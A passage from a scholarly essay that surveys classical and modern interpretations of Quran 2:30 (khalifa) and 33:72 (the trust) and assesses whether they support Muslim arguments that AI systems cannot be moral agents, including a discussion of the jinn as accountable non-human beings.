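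Commentators used a related verse, 24:55, in the dispute between Sunnis and Shia. In it God promises believers who do good that He will make them successors on earth, as He did with those before them. Al-Tha'labi read the verse as a clear sign that the caliphate of Abu Bakr, the first caliph, was rightful, and al-Razi and al-Qurtubi used it against the Shia claim that Muhammad had designated Ali. Liew thinks that commentary and political theory shared a language and that ideas passed easily from one to the other. He does not accuse the commentators of writing propaganda, which would have ruined their reputations.

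Few people held the medieval office, and this matters for the argument about machines. An Adam who enforces God's rulings and punishments is a prophet and a ruler. Most human beings are neither but are still under taklif, so on this reading a person can be fully responsible without being God's deputy.

### Whether God can have a khalifa

The older objection to the title "God's khalifa" is that a khalifa takes the place of someone who has died or gone away, and God does neither. A fatwa in IslamQA's *No one is described as the khaleefah of Allaah* uses this objection to reject the claim that Muslims are God's khalifas. It argues that God is never absent from His dominion, so He would not appoint anyone to stand in for Him. Instead, He destroys one person or nation after another and lets others succeed them in populating the earth.

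The same page quotes al-Nawawi, a thirteenth-century jurist, who lists "khalifa of God" among the expressions Muslims should avoid using for a ruler. He reports that when a man addressed Abu Bakr by that title, Abu Bakr answered that he was the khalifa of Muhammad and was content with that. When a man called Umar, the second caliph, by the same title, Umar told him he had gone too far and listed the names he would accept, beginning with the one his mother gave him. Al-Mawardi reports that some scholars allowed the title because a ruler carries out God's laws, but most forbade it and considered anyone who used it a wrongdoer.

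These reports show that many Muslims found the phrase offensive at an early date, or at least that later scholars believed so. They are weaker evidence about the meaning of 2:30, because Abu Bakr and Umar were refusing a ruler's title, perhaps out of modesty, not explaining the verse. Someone could think it presumptuous for a ruler to call himself God's deputy and still believe that God made Adam one.

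Abdul Rahman Kilani, a Pakistani commentator whom Rabbani quotes at length, answers the argument from absence by holding that an authority can delegate powers while present. He points to the world's diplomatic systems, a slightly awkward example because ambassadors work where the head of state is absent. A better example would be a judge who sits in a king's name in the king's own capital and replaces nobody. Kilani's reply shows that the idea of God's deputy is coherent. It does not show that khalifa has this meaning in 2:30, and al-Khalil's dictionary definition does mention a predecessor.

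*Islam and the Quran* tries to refute the title from the angels' words. A successor follows his predecessor, so if humans were God's successors, the angels would be asking whether God would create someone to follow Him in shedding blood, which would insult God. This argument works only against people who think a khalifa must resemble the one he stands for. Aryan and Mostashreq (2025), for example, support the title in *The Thematic Domain of Human Succession from God* partly by the principle that a successor's attributes match those of the one he succeeds. But a deputy can be bad, and then the angels would reasonably be asking why God should give the post to such a creature when they already praise Him. In the *Jalalayn*, which takes the khalifa to be Adam acting for God, the angels add that they are more worthy of the position.

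Ibn Taymiyya (d. 1328), whom later Salafis revere, seems to have given humans little role as deputies. The Persian study *چیستی انسان و چگونگی تبیین خلافت الهی در اندیشه ابن‌تیمیه* ("What the human being is and how Ibn Taymiyya explains divine vicegerency") concludes that his works present humans as wholly earthly creatures with no power to affect or manage the world. The study is unsympathetic to him, and he might not have agreed with this description of his views.

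### How all humans became deputies

Madrasa Discourses' *Islamic Vicegerency* says that the purpose of humanity as a whole was a marginal question for medieval Muslims, and that it grew important when modern Muslims wanted a general account of human activity and not only rulings on what is permitted or forbidden. Tlili dates the change in the meaning of khalifa to the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. Before then, she says, the word referred to God's representatives among other people, who were usually prophets and sometimes caliphs. Afterwards it referred to all humans, or at least all Muslims, as His representatives among nonhuman creatures.

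Critics often trace the doctrine to the Egyptian reformer Muhammad Abduh (d. 1905) and his disciple Rashid Rida. Lazhar answers that sayings attributed to Muhammad, his companions and the next generation already contain it, and the reports Ibn Adil cites partly support him. Lazhar agrees, however, that earlier scholars left the idea vague. The idea of human vicegerency probably predates the modern writers, who turned a remark about Adam into a doctrine.

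Their versions differ a good deal. IslamOnline's *من دلالات (إني جاعل في الأرض خليفة)* ("Some implications of 'I am placing a khalifa on earth'") quotes Ibn Ashur, who describes humankind as the species that is "sultan of the earth" and manages its affairs. Environmentalists prefer to speak of care. *Vicegerency and Nature* (Murad, 2015) says that one of their main rallying cries in the Islamic world is the idea that humanity is God's vicegerent and thus the steward of nature.

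The political version had the widest consequences. Maududi, who founded the party Jamaat-e-Islami in 1941, taught that God alone is sovereign and that humans are His deputies, commissioned to carry out His law. According to Saleem, some scholars coined the term "popular vicegerency" for this kind of doctrine, in contrast to the "popular sovereignty" of democracies. Sayyid Qutb, an Egyptian writer whom Nasser's government executed in 1966, concluded that Muslims have a collective duty to establish God's rule, and that Muslim societies under human law had returned to the ignorance of pre-Islamic Arabia. Fadzli Adam (2001), in *The Concept of Khilafah According to Selected Sunni and Shiʿi Qur'anic Commentaries*, compares medieval commentators with Maududi, Qutb and the Shia commentator Tabataba'i, and finds that the three modern writers revised the concept considerably.

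Islam.wiki challenges the political version by asking which humans are the deputies. If all of them are, nobody has a special claim to rule in God's name. If only those who know and apply God's law are, then the title belongs to scholars or rulers, and most people lack it. Saleem notices the same problem in Quran 24:55, where God promises to make believers khalifas. It would be odd to promise them something they already have by birth. A defender can reply that 24:55 promises political power, which differs from the standing of all humans in 2:30. But then the two verses use related words in different senses, and the defender can no longer cite one to explain the other.

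### The trust as vicegerency

Once writers had made every human a deputy, they could easily identify the deputyship with the trust, which 33:72 says "the human being" bore. Kilani does this in his first sentence on the verse in *Surah Al-Ahzaab (33) — Ayah 72*, where he calls the trust "the burden of vicegerency". His proof is that God told the angels He would place a vicegerent on earth. In Kilani's retelling, God asks the heavens, the earth and the mountains whether they would become His vicegerents if He gave them intellect and free choice. They would have to carry out His commands while being able to disobey. They are afraid and decline, but the human being, a weak creature that dies within minutes without air, agrees.

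Maududi's commentary on 33:72 likewise explains the trust as the khilafa that God gave to humans on earth, and Akram Nadwi's article, discussed in the first section, gives much the same explanation. Academic writing now commonly equates the two as well. The abstract of *Human Succession in Islam and civilization transformations*, in the *Jordan Journal of Islamic Studies*, identifies the "great trust" with being God's successor without argument.

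Kilani gives an argument, but it is circular. In his comments on 2:30, which Rabbani quotes, he chooses the opinion that Adam was God's deputy over the opinion that Adam was the successor of the jinn because, he says, 33:72 supports it. In his comments on 33:72, he cites 2:30 as the reason the trust is vicegerency. He is also wrong that all commentators agree that the trust is the responsibility of obeying God's commands and enforcing His laws. Some early authorities identified it with only prayer, fasting and washing, and others with reason.

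A more careful way to connect the verses is to establish from 33:71–73 that humans must answer for what they do, and then observe that a deputy must answer too. This would show that the trust and vicegerency are compatible, which is enough for a sermon on human responsibility and perhaps for a general outlook on life. But an argument against AI moral agency also has to show that machines are excluded from both.

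### Tlili's objections and the idea of a test

Tlili thinks the modern doctrine is wrong as well as new. She argues that God is all-powerful and present everywhere, so He has no use for a representative. A viceroy ranks below his master and above the subjects, which makes him a kind of "mini-god", and associating anything with God is the worst sin in Islam. Even if God wanted a representative, she asks, why would He choose a creature that He calls "most unjust"? The phrase comes from 33:72, the verse on the trust, which she therefore treats as evidence against vicegerency. She adds that the doctrine idealizes human beings and that nobody can say what the job involves. She asks whether humans are supposed to decide which animals live and which die, whether they owe anything to wild animals, and how creation managed before humans arrived.

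The best answer to the first objection is that God may appoint a deputy to test the deputy. Teachers who don't need help sometimes put a pupil in charge of the class for an hour to see how the pupil does. The Quran gives this idea some support. In 10:14 God makes people successors "to see how you would act", and in 6:165 He raises some above others to try them by what He has given them. Rabbani quotes a saying of Muhammad from the collection *Sahih Muslim* that the world is sweet and green, and that God will make people successors in it and see how they act. Islam.wiki credits al-Qurtubi with the similar view that if Adam acted for God, he did so as a commission of trust and responsibility, because God does not need deputies.

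A test also answers the objection about injustice, since there would be little point in testing a creature that could not fail. Tlili asks why God would choose such a creature, and the angels ask a similar question in 2:30. God replies that He knows something they do not, and appoints the khalifa without denying that humans will shed blood. Someone who thinks human wickedness rules out the appointment has to explain why it did not do so in the verse.

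The "mini-god" charge depends on how much authority the deputy has. Rabbani sensibly allows people to say that humans are responsible for carrying out God's commands, but not that they act in God's stead or perform His actions. An official who must apply a law he did not make, and who will stand trial for how he applied it, does not share the lawgiver's rank. Much environmental and political writing about humanity as ruler of the earth gives the deputy more authority than this, and Tlili's objection does apply to that writing. In *Eco-Relational Khalifah*, Afif and Setiawan make the related complaint that modern commentaries in general treat humans as dominators of other creatures.

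Her question about what the deputy's job is remains harder to answer. The idea of a test does not help, because a test needs a task and the defender still has to say what the task is. If it is to obey God's commands, "deputy" is another name for a mukallaf, a being under taklif, and the special title adds nothing. If it is something more, such as running the earth on God's behalf, the defender has to find support for that in the Quran.

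The verses about testing defend vicegerency against the charge of absurdity, but they are at least as good evidence for the rival view that khalifa means "successor". The people in 10:14 and 7:129 come after others whom God destroyed or may destroy, so He is testing successors. These verses show that people can be placed on earth and held to account without being anyone's deputy.

### Idris and Ghaffar on accountability

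Idris, who died in 2025, wanted to keep human accountability but give up the claim to rule. According to Islam.wiki, he held that khalifa in the Quran often means a successor and never a divine deputy with delegated sovereignty. On this view, humans are servants of God, who alone has dominion, and trustees of what He has given them. A trustee does not own the property and cannot change the terms of the trust. Idris's disagreement with Maududi and Qutb was not a secular one, since he supported Islamic government in principle.

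The position is attractive, but if khalifa only means "successor", Idris must get the idea of trusteeship from other verses, such as the one on the trust or those that call humans God's servants. An heir can succeed to property without being a trustee of it. Islam.wiki also says that the classical commentators, with very few exceptions, did not find human sovereignty or political vicegerency in 2:30. This is a fair judgement on Maududi's theory of the state, but it gives too little weight to al-Razi, al-Qurtubi and the others who called Adam God's deputy and gave him a ruler's duties.

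Ghaffar (2026), in *History and political Theology*, also connects khalifa with accountability. He compares the Quran's use of the word with ideas about kings who rule on God's behalf in Christian literature in Syriac, a form of Aramaic. He concludes that the Quran rejects the idea that one group of believers replaces another in history and challenges the hope for a messianic ruler who fulfils what earlier figures foreshadowed. In his reading, khalifa mainly emphasizes that humans are political by nature and that each is continuously accountable to the Creator.

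Ghaffar's reading fits the verse about David well, because God warns the king there against his own desires, and it explains why God would use the same word for a king and for Adam. It fits the plural verses less well, because one people plainly does come after another in them, although most of the peoples who disappear are unbelievers and Ghaffar's point concerns believers. His reading also supports the argument about AI less than it may seem to. It holds each individual directly accountable to God, but not because humanity holds a post that other beings lack. Even if every human being is accountable, concluding that nothing else could be requires another premise.

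### If khalifa means only "successor"

If the early commentators al-Qadi discusses are right, God told the angels only that a new creature would live on earth after the jinn, or that its generations would replace one another. Verse 2:30 then gives humans no office that an AI system lacks, so it doesn't support the second step of the argument about machines, that humans are God's deputies. Wan Ismail and Abdelaziz, whose framework for AI begins from the human being as khalifa, would have to base it on another text.

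Succession cannot replace the office of vicegerent in the argument, because it has little to do with moral agency. Animals also succeed one another across generations, and nobody becomes responsible merely by coming after someone else. So whether a machine has taken over a task from humans does not determine whether it is a moral agent.

The Quran does not reserve succession for humans either. In the story about the jinn, the earth passes from one kind of creature to another. In 43:60 God says that He could have made angels succeed one another on the earth if He had willed. In 6:133 He tells people that He can remove them and let whatever He wills succeed them. Islam and the Quran has "whomever" here instead of "whatever", but the Arabic word is ma, which usually means "what". The pronoun is weak evidence for non-human successors, because the verse goes on to compare the change with the way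 God raised its hearers from the descendants of another people, which suggests more humans. Still, it would be hard to use these verses to support a rule that only humans can ever be successors on earth.

Saleem's reading weakens the argument further. If a khalifa is whoever has power and authority, then a machine that gained control over people's lives would become more like a khalifa. That might be a good reason to keep such power away from machines, but it would not be a reason to think they are incapable of doing wrong with it.

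A defender of the argument from 2:30 could turn to the verses in which God makes people successors to see how they will act. These verses connect life on earth with responsibility, and God addresses people in them, not machines. But they link responsibility to being tested, and they do not mention who else God might test. The defender would then have to rely on 33:72, which at least contrasts humans with other things, unlike the word "successor".

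The modern doctrine can still be true on other grounds. A Muslim may accept the reports that Ibn Adil cites, or follow al-Razi and al-Qurtubi on Adam and extend what they say to his descendants. Yusuf Ali takes a view like this and adds a condition that bears on machines. He writes that the perfect vicegerent has the power of initiative but always reflects the will of the one he represents. He supposes that angels, though perfect, have no independent will and so cannot have the dignity of vicegerents. A program that only executes instructions would fall short in the same way, because it would lack a will. But whether a program lacks a will depends on the program, however khalifa is translated.

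## How the verses are used to deny that AI is a moral agent

It helps to separate three arguments against AI moral agency, which rest on a covenant, a capacity and an office. The capacity argument concerns what a being must be like, as when Yusuf Ali writes that a perfect vicegerent has a will of his own. The covenant and office arguments rest on past acts of God, the offer in 33:72 and the appointment in 2:30. This difference matters because a machine can gain new abilities but cannot take part in a past event. Writers on AI often mix the two kinds of reason without saying so. They may write that a machine has no intentions and, a line later, that God entrusted the earth to humans, as if these were a single reason.

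### The covenant argument

This argument treats the trust as an agreement between God and humankind:

1. A being is a moral agent only if it bears the trust.
2. A being bears the trust only if it, or the kind to which it belongs, took the trust on from God.
3. Human beings took it on, and no machine did.
4. Therefore no machine is a moral agent.

The argument does not depend on how intelligent a machine is, just as an accountant who never joined a partnership does not owe its debts, however well she understands its books. The second premise has to refer to kinds because nobody alive today remembers accepting the trust. People count as parties to it through their descent from Adam, or because they testified to God before they were born. A machine has human makers but no human ancestors, so it does not qualify through descent.

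In the *Jalalayn*'s account, the mountains understood God's offer and declined it. This is the best support for separating this argument from any claim about abilities, but it also makes it harder to argue that a lifeless object could never be a party to the covenant.

If 33:72 is a parable, as al-Zamakhshari thought it might be, a defender who wants to exclude machines has to use the capacity argument and say what machines lack by nature. The covenant argument also cannot explain responsibility on its own. A newborn belongs to the kind that took on the trust but is not a mukallaf, a person answerable under religious law, so being answerable must also depend on something besides the covenant, such as a mature and sane mind.

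### The capacity argument

The capacity argument begins with what the trust demands of whoever bears it:

1. A being is a moral agent only if it bears the trust.
2. Bearing the trust requires reason, will and intention.
3. No AI system has these.
4. Therefore no AI system is a moral agent.

*Kalām, Humans and AI* (2026), an article on Islamic theology (kalam) in the journal *Religions*, quotes a useful version of the second premise from Abd al-Jabbar, a leading theologian of the rationalist Mutazila who died in the eleventh century. He defined a mukallaf as someone who is "capable, knowledgeable, cognizant, living, and willing". God imposes an act only on a being that can perform it, knows how to carry it out and can make it happen in one way rather than another. A thermostat would not qualify because it turns on the heating but cannot do otherwise, and neither would a sleepwalker who opens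 the front door without knowing it.

The conclusion still follows without the trust if one replaces the first two premises with "a being is a moral agent only if it has reason, will and intention", and many philosophers who have never read the Quran would accept that premise. This makes the argument useful for addressing non-Muslims, but it also means that 33:72 contributes very little to it.

### The office argument

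The office argument relies on 2:30 and on reading khalifa as "deputy":

1. Only God's khalifa is a moral agent.
2. Only God can appoint His khalifa.
3. God appointed human beings and has not appointed any machine.
4. Therefore no machine is a moral agent.

The second premise is well supported for anyone who accepts that reading. God Himself appoints the khalifa in 2:30, and in 38:26 He appoints David. The angels in 2:30 can speak, ask questions and praise God, yet He does not appoint them, so neither ability nor piety makes someone a khalifa. On this argument, a company cannot make its AI system a khalifa by putting it in charge of a hospital.

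The first premise is much weaker, because an office gives its holder authority, and people can do wrong without authority. A lawyer may know more law than any judge and still have no power to sentence anyone until the state appoints her, but she would do wrong if she put on a robe and passed sentence anyway. Similarly, a few verses after 2:30, God condemns Satan for refusing to bow to Adam, although Satan is not the khalifa. The office argument therefore gives a Muslim some reason to deny that machines may rule or judge in God's name, but much less reason to think that they are unable to do wrong.

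### What writers on AI cite the verses for

Most recent Muslim writers on AI who cite these verses use them to tell people how to behave. Abdelnour (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Islamic Theology of Technology*, cites 6:165, where God makes people successors on the earth, to show that humans are responsible for their tools. He infers from 2:30, the verse about the khalifa, that stewards should develop creation as well as preserve it, and presents AI as a possible continuation of the work of scientists such as Ibn Sina and al-Khwarizmi. He reads the verse more as a reason to build AI with care than as a statement about what AI can never be.

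Razzaq and Razzaq (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Moral Responsibility*, cite 2:30, 6:165 and 33:72 together. They infer that developers, institutions and policymakers are trustees, who must not exploit vulnerable people or use their data without consent. They also call personal data, and technology itself, an amana, which makes the machine something that human beings hold in trust. That is an ordinary sense of the Arabic word, but it does not show that the machine lacks agency, because people can be in someone's care and still be moral agents. AbuTaleb and colleagues quote Muhammad's saying that everyone is a shepherd and responsible for a flock. The fuller form of the saying counts a ruler's subjects among the flocks, and those subjects can sin.

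Razzaq and Razzaq's argument about delegation has a similar gap. They hold that people cannot delegate moral agency, intention and accountability to machines without undermining human responsibility and dignity. Their example is an autonomous weapon that selects and attacks targets without human deliberation. They object that it removes moral intention from the decision to kill, and that current systems cannot reliably tell civilians from combatants. Better sensors might meet the second objection but not the first. Even the first, though, mainly restricts what commanders may do. A commander who lets a mercenary decide whom to kill may not disclaim responsibility for a massacre, even though the mercenary is a moral agent. So forbidding people to pass their responsibility to a machine does not imply that the machine could have none of its own.

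### What the denial rests on

These writers nearly always use the capacity argument to explain why AI is not a moral agent. *Kalām, Humans and AI* is the clearest example. It mentions vicegerency once, quoting 6:165 in a passage on what a human being is, and it cites neither 33:72 nor 2:30. Its later argument against machines does not depend on vicegerency. The article describes reason as a faculty for recognizing God and judging right and wrong, and argues that current AI systems are tied to data instead of truth. It also argues that an action belongs to a person because of the intention behind it, as in the hadith that actions depend on intentions, and that AI outputs have no intention behind them. Finally, it argues that machines lack the soul (nafs) and spirit (ruh) that God gives to humans.

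The article distinguishes creation in the strict sense, which belongs to God, from origination, the making of things out of existing materials. It grants that AI systems originate texts and images. But the Mutazila, on whom it mostly relies, connected human responsibility with origination. Abd al-Jabbar argued that people really bring about their own acts, because we praise a benefactor and blame a wrongdoer but do not praise or blame anyone for being beautiful or ugly. If machines also originate things, only knowledge, will and intention separate a careless doctor from a faulty medical chatbot. The rival Ashari school held that God creates every act and that the human power to act has no real effect. On that view, humans and machines do not differ in origination, and a person's causal power could not be what makes that person responsible.

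Abdelnour grants that AI increasingly matches and even surpasses human thinking, but argues that it cannot truly understand because it lacks a heart (qalb). In Islamic thought, the heart is a seat of understanding and moral judgement as well as feeling. He gives the example of an AI leading prayer. It might recite without a mistake, but it would not be praying, because prayer requires intention, consciousness of God and humble reverence.

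Abdelnour supports the claim that understanding belongs to the heart by citing 7:179, which describes those who "have hearts with which they do not understand". This verse supports his argument better than 2:30 does. But it is about jinn as well as humans, so it does not show that only humans have hearts, and it says that some who have hearts fail to understand. Abdelnour does not mean the physical organ, so he also needs a way to tell whether something has a heart in his sense. His evidence is that AI works by recognizing statistical patterns, without consciousness or intention, which is a claim about how AI systems work that no verse settles.

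Wan Ismail and Abdelaziz begin from the human being as God's servant (abd) and khalifa, which resembles the office argument, but they ground human identity in five faculties: intellect, heart, soul, self and fitra, the disposition with which God creates people. They say algorithms cannot replicate the moral and spiritual side of humanity. Appointment and faculties need not conflict, since God may equip those He appoints, as He teaches Adam the names after announcing the khalifa. But if the office depends on appointment, a machine lacks it whatever faculties it has, whereas if it depends on the faculties, a machine that had them would have some claim to it. The title of servant does not help to exclude machines either, because 19:93 says that everyone in the heavens and on earth comes to God as a servant.

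Some versions of the capacity argument include their conclusion among their premises. AbuTaleb and colleagues write that AI systems are only tools because they "lack sentience, will, and moral agency". They conclude that an AI model can never be the direct or indirect cause of harm in Islamic law, since both categories apply only to a mukallaf. Anyone who doubts this conclusion will also doubt that AI lacks moral agency, so only the claims about sentience and will can support it. The Week's *Artificial intelligence and being* (2026) argues that AI is not an intellect because it lacks intention and taklif. This reverses the order used by the jurists, who treated intellect as a condition of taklif, and a child may have a sound intellect before being under taklif.

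AbuTaleb and colleagues make a better argument about issuing religious rulings (fatwas). They reject the objection that teachers and culture "program" human scholars too, but add that their case does not depend on what thinking is made of. A scholar forms an intention, can explain the reasoning behind a ruling, and is liable for it before God and the community. A language model's reasoning is opaque, and no one can answer for it as its author. This is a good reason not to accept a fatwa from a chatbot today, even for someone with no settled view about machine minds. It is a weaker reason to deny that AI is a moral agent at all. Intention and the ability to explain one's reasoning are again capacities, and someone who thinks a machine might be a moral agent would want proof that it is not liable before God.

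### The nearest thing to a covenant argument

In *Conscience after Code*, Rehman and Khalid make the trust (Amanah) part of their case against AI. They quote 33:72 in full as the first foundation of their ethics of AI and infer that humans may not surrender moral direction to an instrument they have made. AI, they write, "cannot inherit moral authority". The word "inherit" suits a covenant or an office better than a capacity, because an inheritance doesn't depend on the heir's ability. In response to the charge that they romanticize humans and demonize tools, they say that a tool does not become a rightful moral leader merely by growing more capable. They hold the human being, "as bearer of Amanah", answerable for what happens.

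This part of Rehman and Khalid's case depends on 33:72. But in the same reply they say that humans remain responsible because only humans have intention and accountability in the full moral sense. Elsewhere they add the ability to restrain oneself when nobody is watching, and their example is a person who is fasting and could easily eat in secret but does not. Researchers could at least partly test machines for this ability by comparing how a system behaves when its inputs do and do not suggest that people are monitoring it. So Rehman and Khalid also rely on the argument from capacity, and it is hard to tell whether they would keep that argument or the one from 33:72 if the two led to different conclusions.

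Their conclusion is also about authority more than agency. Their main worry is that people will let software make their moral decisions and lose the habit of judging for themselves. A Muslim could share that worry and accept their remedy, that AI should assist the human conscience and never lead it, while believing that a future machine might be capable of wrongdoing. Being capable of wrongdoing does not entitle someone to authority, which is why parents do not let a twelve-year-old run the household even though the child can lie and knows that lying is wrong.

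### If an AI came to understand and to choose

If engineers built a system that understood commands, weighed reasons and made its own choices, the third premise of the capacity argument would be false, and the argument would fail.

*Kalām, Humans and AI* partly anticipates this. It distinguishes narrow AI, built for particular tasks, from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could understand and learn in any field, and says that the question of agency will look very different for AGI. It denies that AI has reason "at least currently", and asks without answering whether programmers could orient a machine towards God. Yet it concludes that human and machine knowledge differ in nature and not in degree, which should apply to AGI too. Its evidence better supports the more cautious claim that AI currently lacks reason. The article relies on John Searle's 1980 argument that a system can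 produce the right words without understanding them, and on critics who wrote about language models in 2019 and 2021. It also acknowledges that AI has proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades or longer. It is right that such success does not prove understanding, but the mistakes of older systems are not good evidence that newer ones lack it.

Schools of theology differ on whether the imagined machine would have duties. According to the Mutazila, reason alone can recognize that manifest injustice is wrong. A machine with a sound intellect would therefore have at least some duties as soon as it could grasp them, and would seem to need no separate covenant. For the Ashari jurists, obligations begin when God addresses someone. The machine would be fit for taklif but not yet under it, and someone would have to determine whether the Quran's commands are addressed to it.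 Because the article favors the Mutazila, its denial of AI agency depends more on the state of technology than an Ashari denial would.

A defender of the capacity argument can instead appeal to the soul, whose presence no behaviour could reveal for certain. *Kalām, Humans and AI* quotes other scholars who hold that only God bestows a soul. This premise means that engineers could not give a machine a soul, but it doesn't prevent God from doing so. The defender would have to add that God has not done it and never will. The argument would then depend on an act of God, like the arguments from the covenant and the office, and not on anything that a study of the machine could discover.

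The other two arguments would still apply to the changed machine, since it would not have been a party to the covenant and God would not have announced its appointment. But each argument needs a further premise, that the covenant or the office is closed to newcomers. Without it, the premises show only that God has not included machines so far, and the conclusion cannot extend to every machine that people will ever build.

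A Muslim might try to avoid this problem by arguing that revelation has ended. The Quran calls Muhammad the seal of the prophets (33:40), and Muslims generally infer that no prophet will bring a new scripture. No future revelation could then announce that God had extended the trust to a machine, so believers should always act as if He had not. This is a sensible default, and it is probably enough for deciding whom to accept as a judge or prayer leader. But it concerns only what people could know, and God might hold a machine responsible without telling them. Muslims also decide whether someone is a mukallaf from signs of maturity and sanity, without waiting for a revelation about each person. If a machine showed comparable signs, the defender would need to explain why they count for a teenager and not for the machine, and would again have to say that only humans can be parties to the trust.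 Whether the Quran supports that claim is discussed in "Whether the Quran gives the trust to humans alone".

### The charge of circularity

If the trust is moral responsibility itself, the covenant argument seems circular. The claim that responsibility belongs to humans does not explain why a machine could not be responsible.

A defender can reply that a revealed premise is not meant to follow from facts about capacities. If a man's will leaves his house to his younger daughter, she does not have to be fitter to own it than her brother, because the house was her father's to give. Similarly, a Muslim who believes that responsibility is God's to assign does not have to derive the assignment from human intelligence. Trust in the Quran gives the believer a reason to accept the premise without already accepting the conclusion about machines, which is enough to answer the charge of circularity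 for the believer.

The reply applies only to what God has revealed. The will in the example leaves a house to one heir, who can own it to the exclusion of everyone else, but one being can have responsibility without taking it from another. Reading the trust in 33:72 as moral responsibility is an interpretation, though a common one, and the verse does not rule out other creatures bearing it. A defender who adds these claims has to argue for them like any other reader of the text, and cannot treat doubt about them as doubt about revelation.

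The reply also gives non-Muslims no reason to accept the premise. Rehman and Khalid respond to a related worry, that Islamic concepts are too particular for a global debate on AI, by saying that people who do not share their beliefs can still understand their main point, that regulation cannot replace a well-formed conscience. Many secular thinkers accept that point for their own reasons, but outsiders can understand the covenant without having any reason to believe in it. Muslim speakers do address the subject across religious lines. In August 2026, Sheikh Shomali gave a lecture, listed as Shafaqna's *AI, human dignity & the future of moral agency*, in response to the papal encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*. To persuade a Catholic who does not accept the Quran as revelation, a speaker would need to argue from capacities, or from something in the Catholic tradition that plays the same role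 as the trust.

This probably explains why writers combine the arguments. The capacity argument can persuade people of any religion or none, but it would fail if machines became sufficiently advanced. If the covenant is closed, the covenant argument could hold however advanced machines become, but only for those who accept the revelation and the interpretation. A Muslim engineer and an atheist colleague may both deny that a chatbot is a moral agent. If the chatbot came to understand what it was doing, the atheist would have to reconsider, while the engineer could still deny it if the Quran does reserve the trust for human beings.

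## Whether the Quran gives the trust to humans alone

The argument from the trust would rule out moral agency for a machine that understood what it was doing only if the Quran reserves the trust for human beings. In 33:72, the heavens, the earth and the mountains decline the trust, and the human being bears it. God does not add that nobody else bore it or ever will.

Arabic can express "only" with a restrictive particle or an unusual word order. In 7:206, for example, "to Him" comes before the verb "prostrate", and Fakhr al-Din al-Razi inferred that the angels nearest to God prostrate to nobody else. The words about the human being in 33:72 have neither, so they leave open whether others bear the trust too. In the same way, "Three banks turned me down, and my sister lent me the money" leaves open whether an uncle also lent some.

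Someone who thinks humans alone bear the trust can answer that "the heavens and the earth" often stands for the whole of creation in the Quran. The website Understanding Islam reads the story this way, saying that God showed all His creations the rewards for passing a test and the punishments for failing it, and that all except man refused the free will that came with it. This is probably the best case for "alone" that the wording allows. But if every other creature refused, the jinn did too, and yet God will punish some of them for failing the test.

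### The jinn as accountable beings

In 51:56 God says He created jinn and humans only to worship Him, and in 6:130 He asks both groups whether messengers came to warn them of the day of judgment. In sura 72 a group of jinn hear the Quran and believe in it. In the opening verses they call it "a wonderful Recital" and promise to worship nobody besides God (Yusuf Ali's translation, given in Makārim Shīrāzī's *Al-Jinn*, part of a Shia commentary). Later they say some of them have submitted to God, while others have strayed and will be fuel for hell (72:14–15).

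Muslim scholars regard the accountability of the jinn as settled. *The accountability of the jinn*, a collection of Sunni texts, quotes the fourteenth-century scholar Ibn al-Qayyim, who wrote that Muslims unanimously expect unbelieving jinn to enter the Fire. In a lecture for Darul Qasim, an Islamic college, Shaykh Amin Kholwadia calls the jinn mukallaf, the technical term for accountable beings. Scholars have disagreed only about how believing jinn are rewarded. Abu Hanifa, the founder of the Hanafi school of law, reportedly held that God merely spares them from hell, whereas al-Razi held that jinn deserve reward and punishment on the same terms as the children of Adam.

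If the trust is moral responsibility, as the first step of the argument about machines assumes, then the jinn bear it too, or something very like it. Yet they lack several things that might seem to explain human responsibility. They do not descend from Adam, God made them from fire, and most scholars hold that the messengers who came to them were all human. Al-Qurtubi, commenting on 6:130, counts them among those who can be addressed and can understand.

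The jinn fit Abd al-Jabbar's definition of a mukallaf, which lists abilities such as knowing and willing. Mariam al-Attar, in Canopy Forum's *What distinguishes humans from AI robots?* (2026), explains that he preferred the word mukallaf to "human being" and that his conditions apply whatever the agent is made of. She nevertheless concludes that moral agency belongs to humans and not to animals or robots. She compares moral agency to the echolocation of bats, which nobody calls "bat exceptionalism". But dolphins also echolocate, and engineers have built sonar, so the comparison undermines her conclusion. She does not discuss the jinn, another non-human case that counts against it.

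### Fitting the jinn to the verse

Kilani counts two kinds of responsible creature, humans and jinn, and asks why only humans appear in 33:72. He answers that humans are the noblest of creatures and have a capacity that jinn lack, so the jinn come into the conversation "only by extension, not originally". He does not say what this capacity is. Presumably he means fitness for vicegerency, since he takes the trust to be vicegerency. He can hardly mean intellect and free choice, because without them the jinn would not deserve punishment. On that reading, the jinn are responsible without being fit for the trust.

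Commentators' readings of the Quran give some support for including the jinn by extension. Al-Qurtubi says that God's message addresses mostly humans but includes the jinn, just as it addresses mostly males but includes females. A commentator could read "the human being" in 33:72 the same way, but the more freely he does so, the less he can rely on the term to exclude other beings.

The order of events is also a reason to doubt that the jinn's responsibility began as an extension of Adam's. God created the jinn before humans (15:27), and in the story that early commentators told about 2:30, the jinn had shed blood on earth and lost their place there before Adam arrived. If God was punishing them, they were answerable before any human had accepted the trust. This objection is only suggestive, because 33:72 gives no date for the offer and the story of the bloodshed comes from reports, not from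 the Quran.

In *Surah Al-Ahzaab (33)*, the Pakistani commentator Bhutvi avoids the difficulty by defining the trust more broadly, as God's legal commands. These leave a choice and carry reward or punishment, whereas nothing can resist His creative commands. Jinn and humans have this choice, though humans also follow creative commands in some matters, such as the beating of the heart. The rest of the universe follows only creative commands, although Bhutvi insists that the heavens and the mountains really do perceive and understand.

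This account groups humans and jinn together from the start, which is simpler than Kilani's solution. Bhutvi's own example shows that a being may have a choice even if its parts have none, since a person can disobey although their heart cannot. A computer therefore cannot be grouped with the rest of the universe just because its circuits cannot disobey the laws that govern them. Whether any machine has a choice depends on the machine itself.

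Another solution is that God gave the jinn a separate charge. On a forum for followers of Javed Ahmad Ghamidi, Ali (2020), in *Quran 33:72*, asks whether the verse implies that only humans have free will. A moderator replies that the verse is not about the jinn, whose free will is clear from Satan's refusal to bow to Adam. The moderator thinks humans, jinn and angels all have free will, but only humans have sovereignty over the earth. Akram Nadwi could give a similar answer, since in *The Meaning of “Indeed, We Offered the Trust to the Heavens”* he identifies the trust with vicegerency.

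A forum reply has little authority, but this position is easier to reconcile with the text than Kilani's, because "the human being" keeps its ordinary meaning. It also weakens the argument about machines the most, because it has to separate the trust from moral agency in order to reserve the trust for humans. If the jinn can sin without the trust, then a machine's lack of the trust does not show that the machine cannot do wrong.

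### Animals

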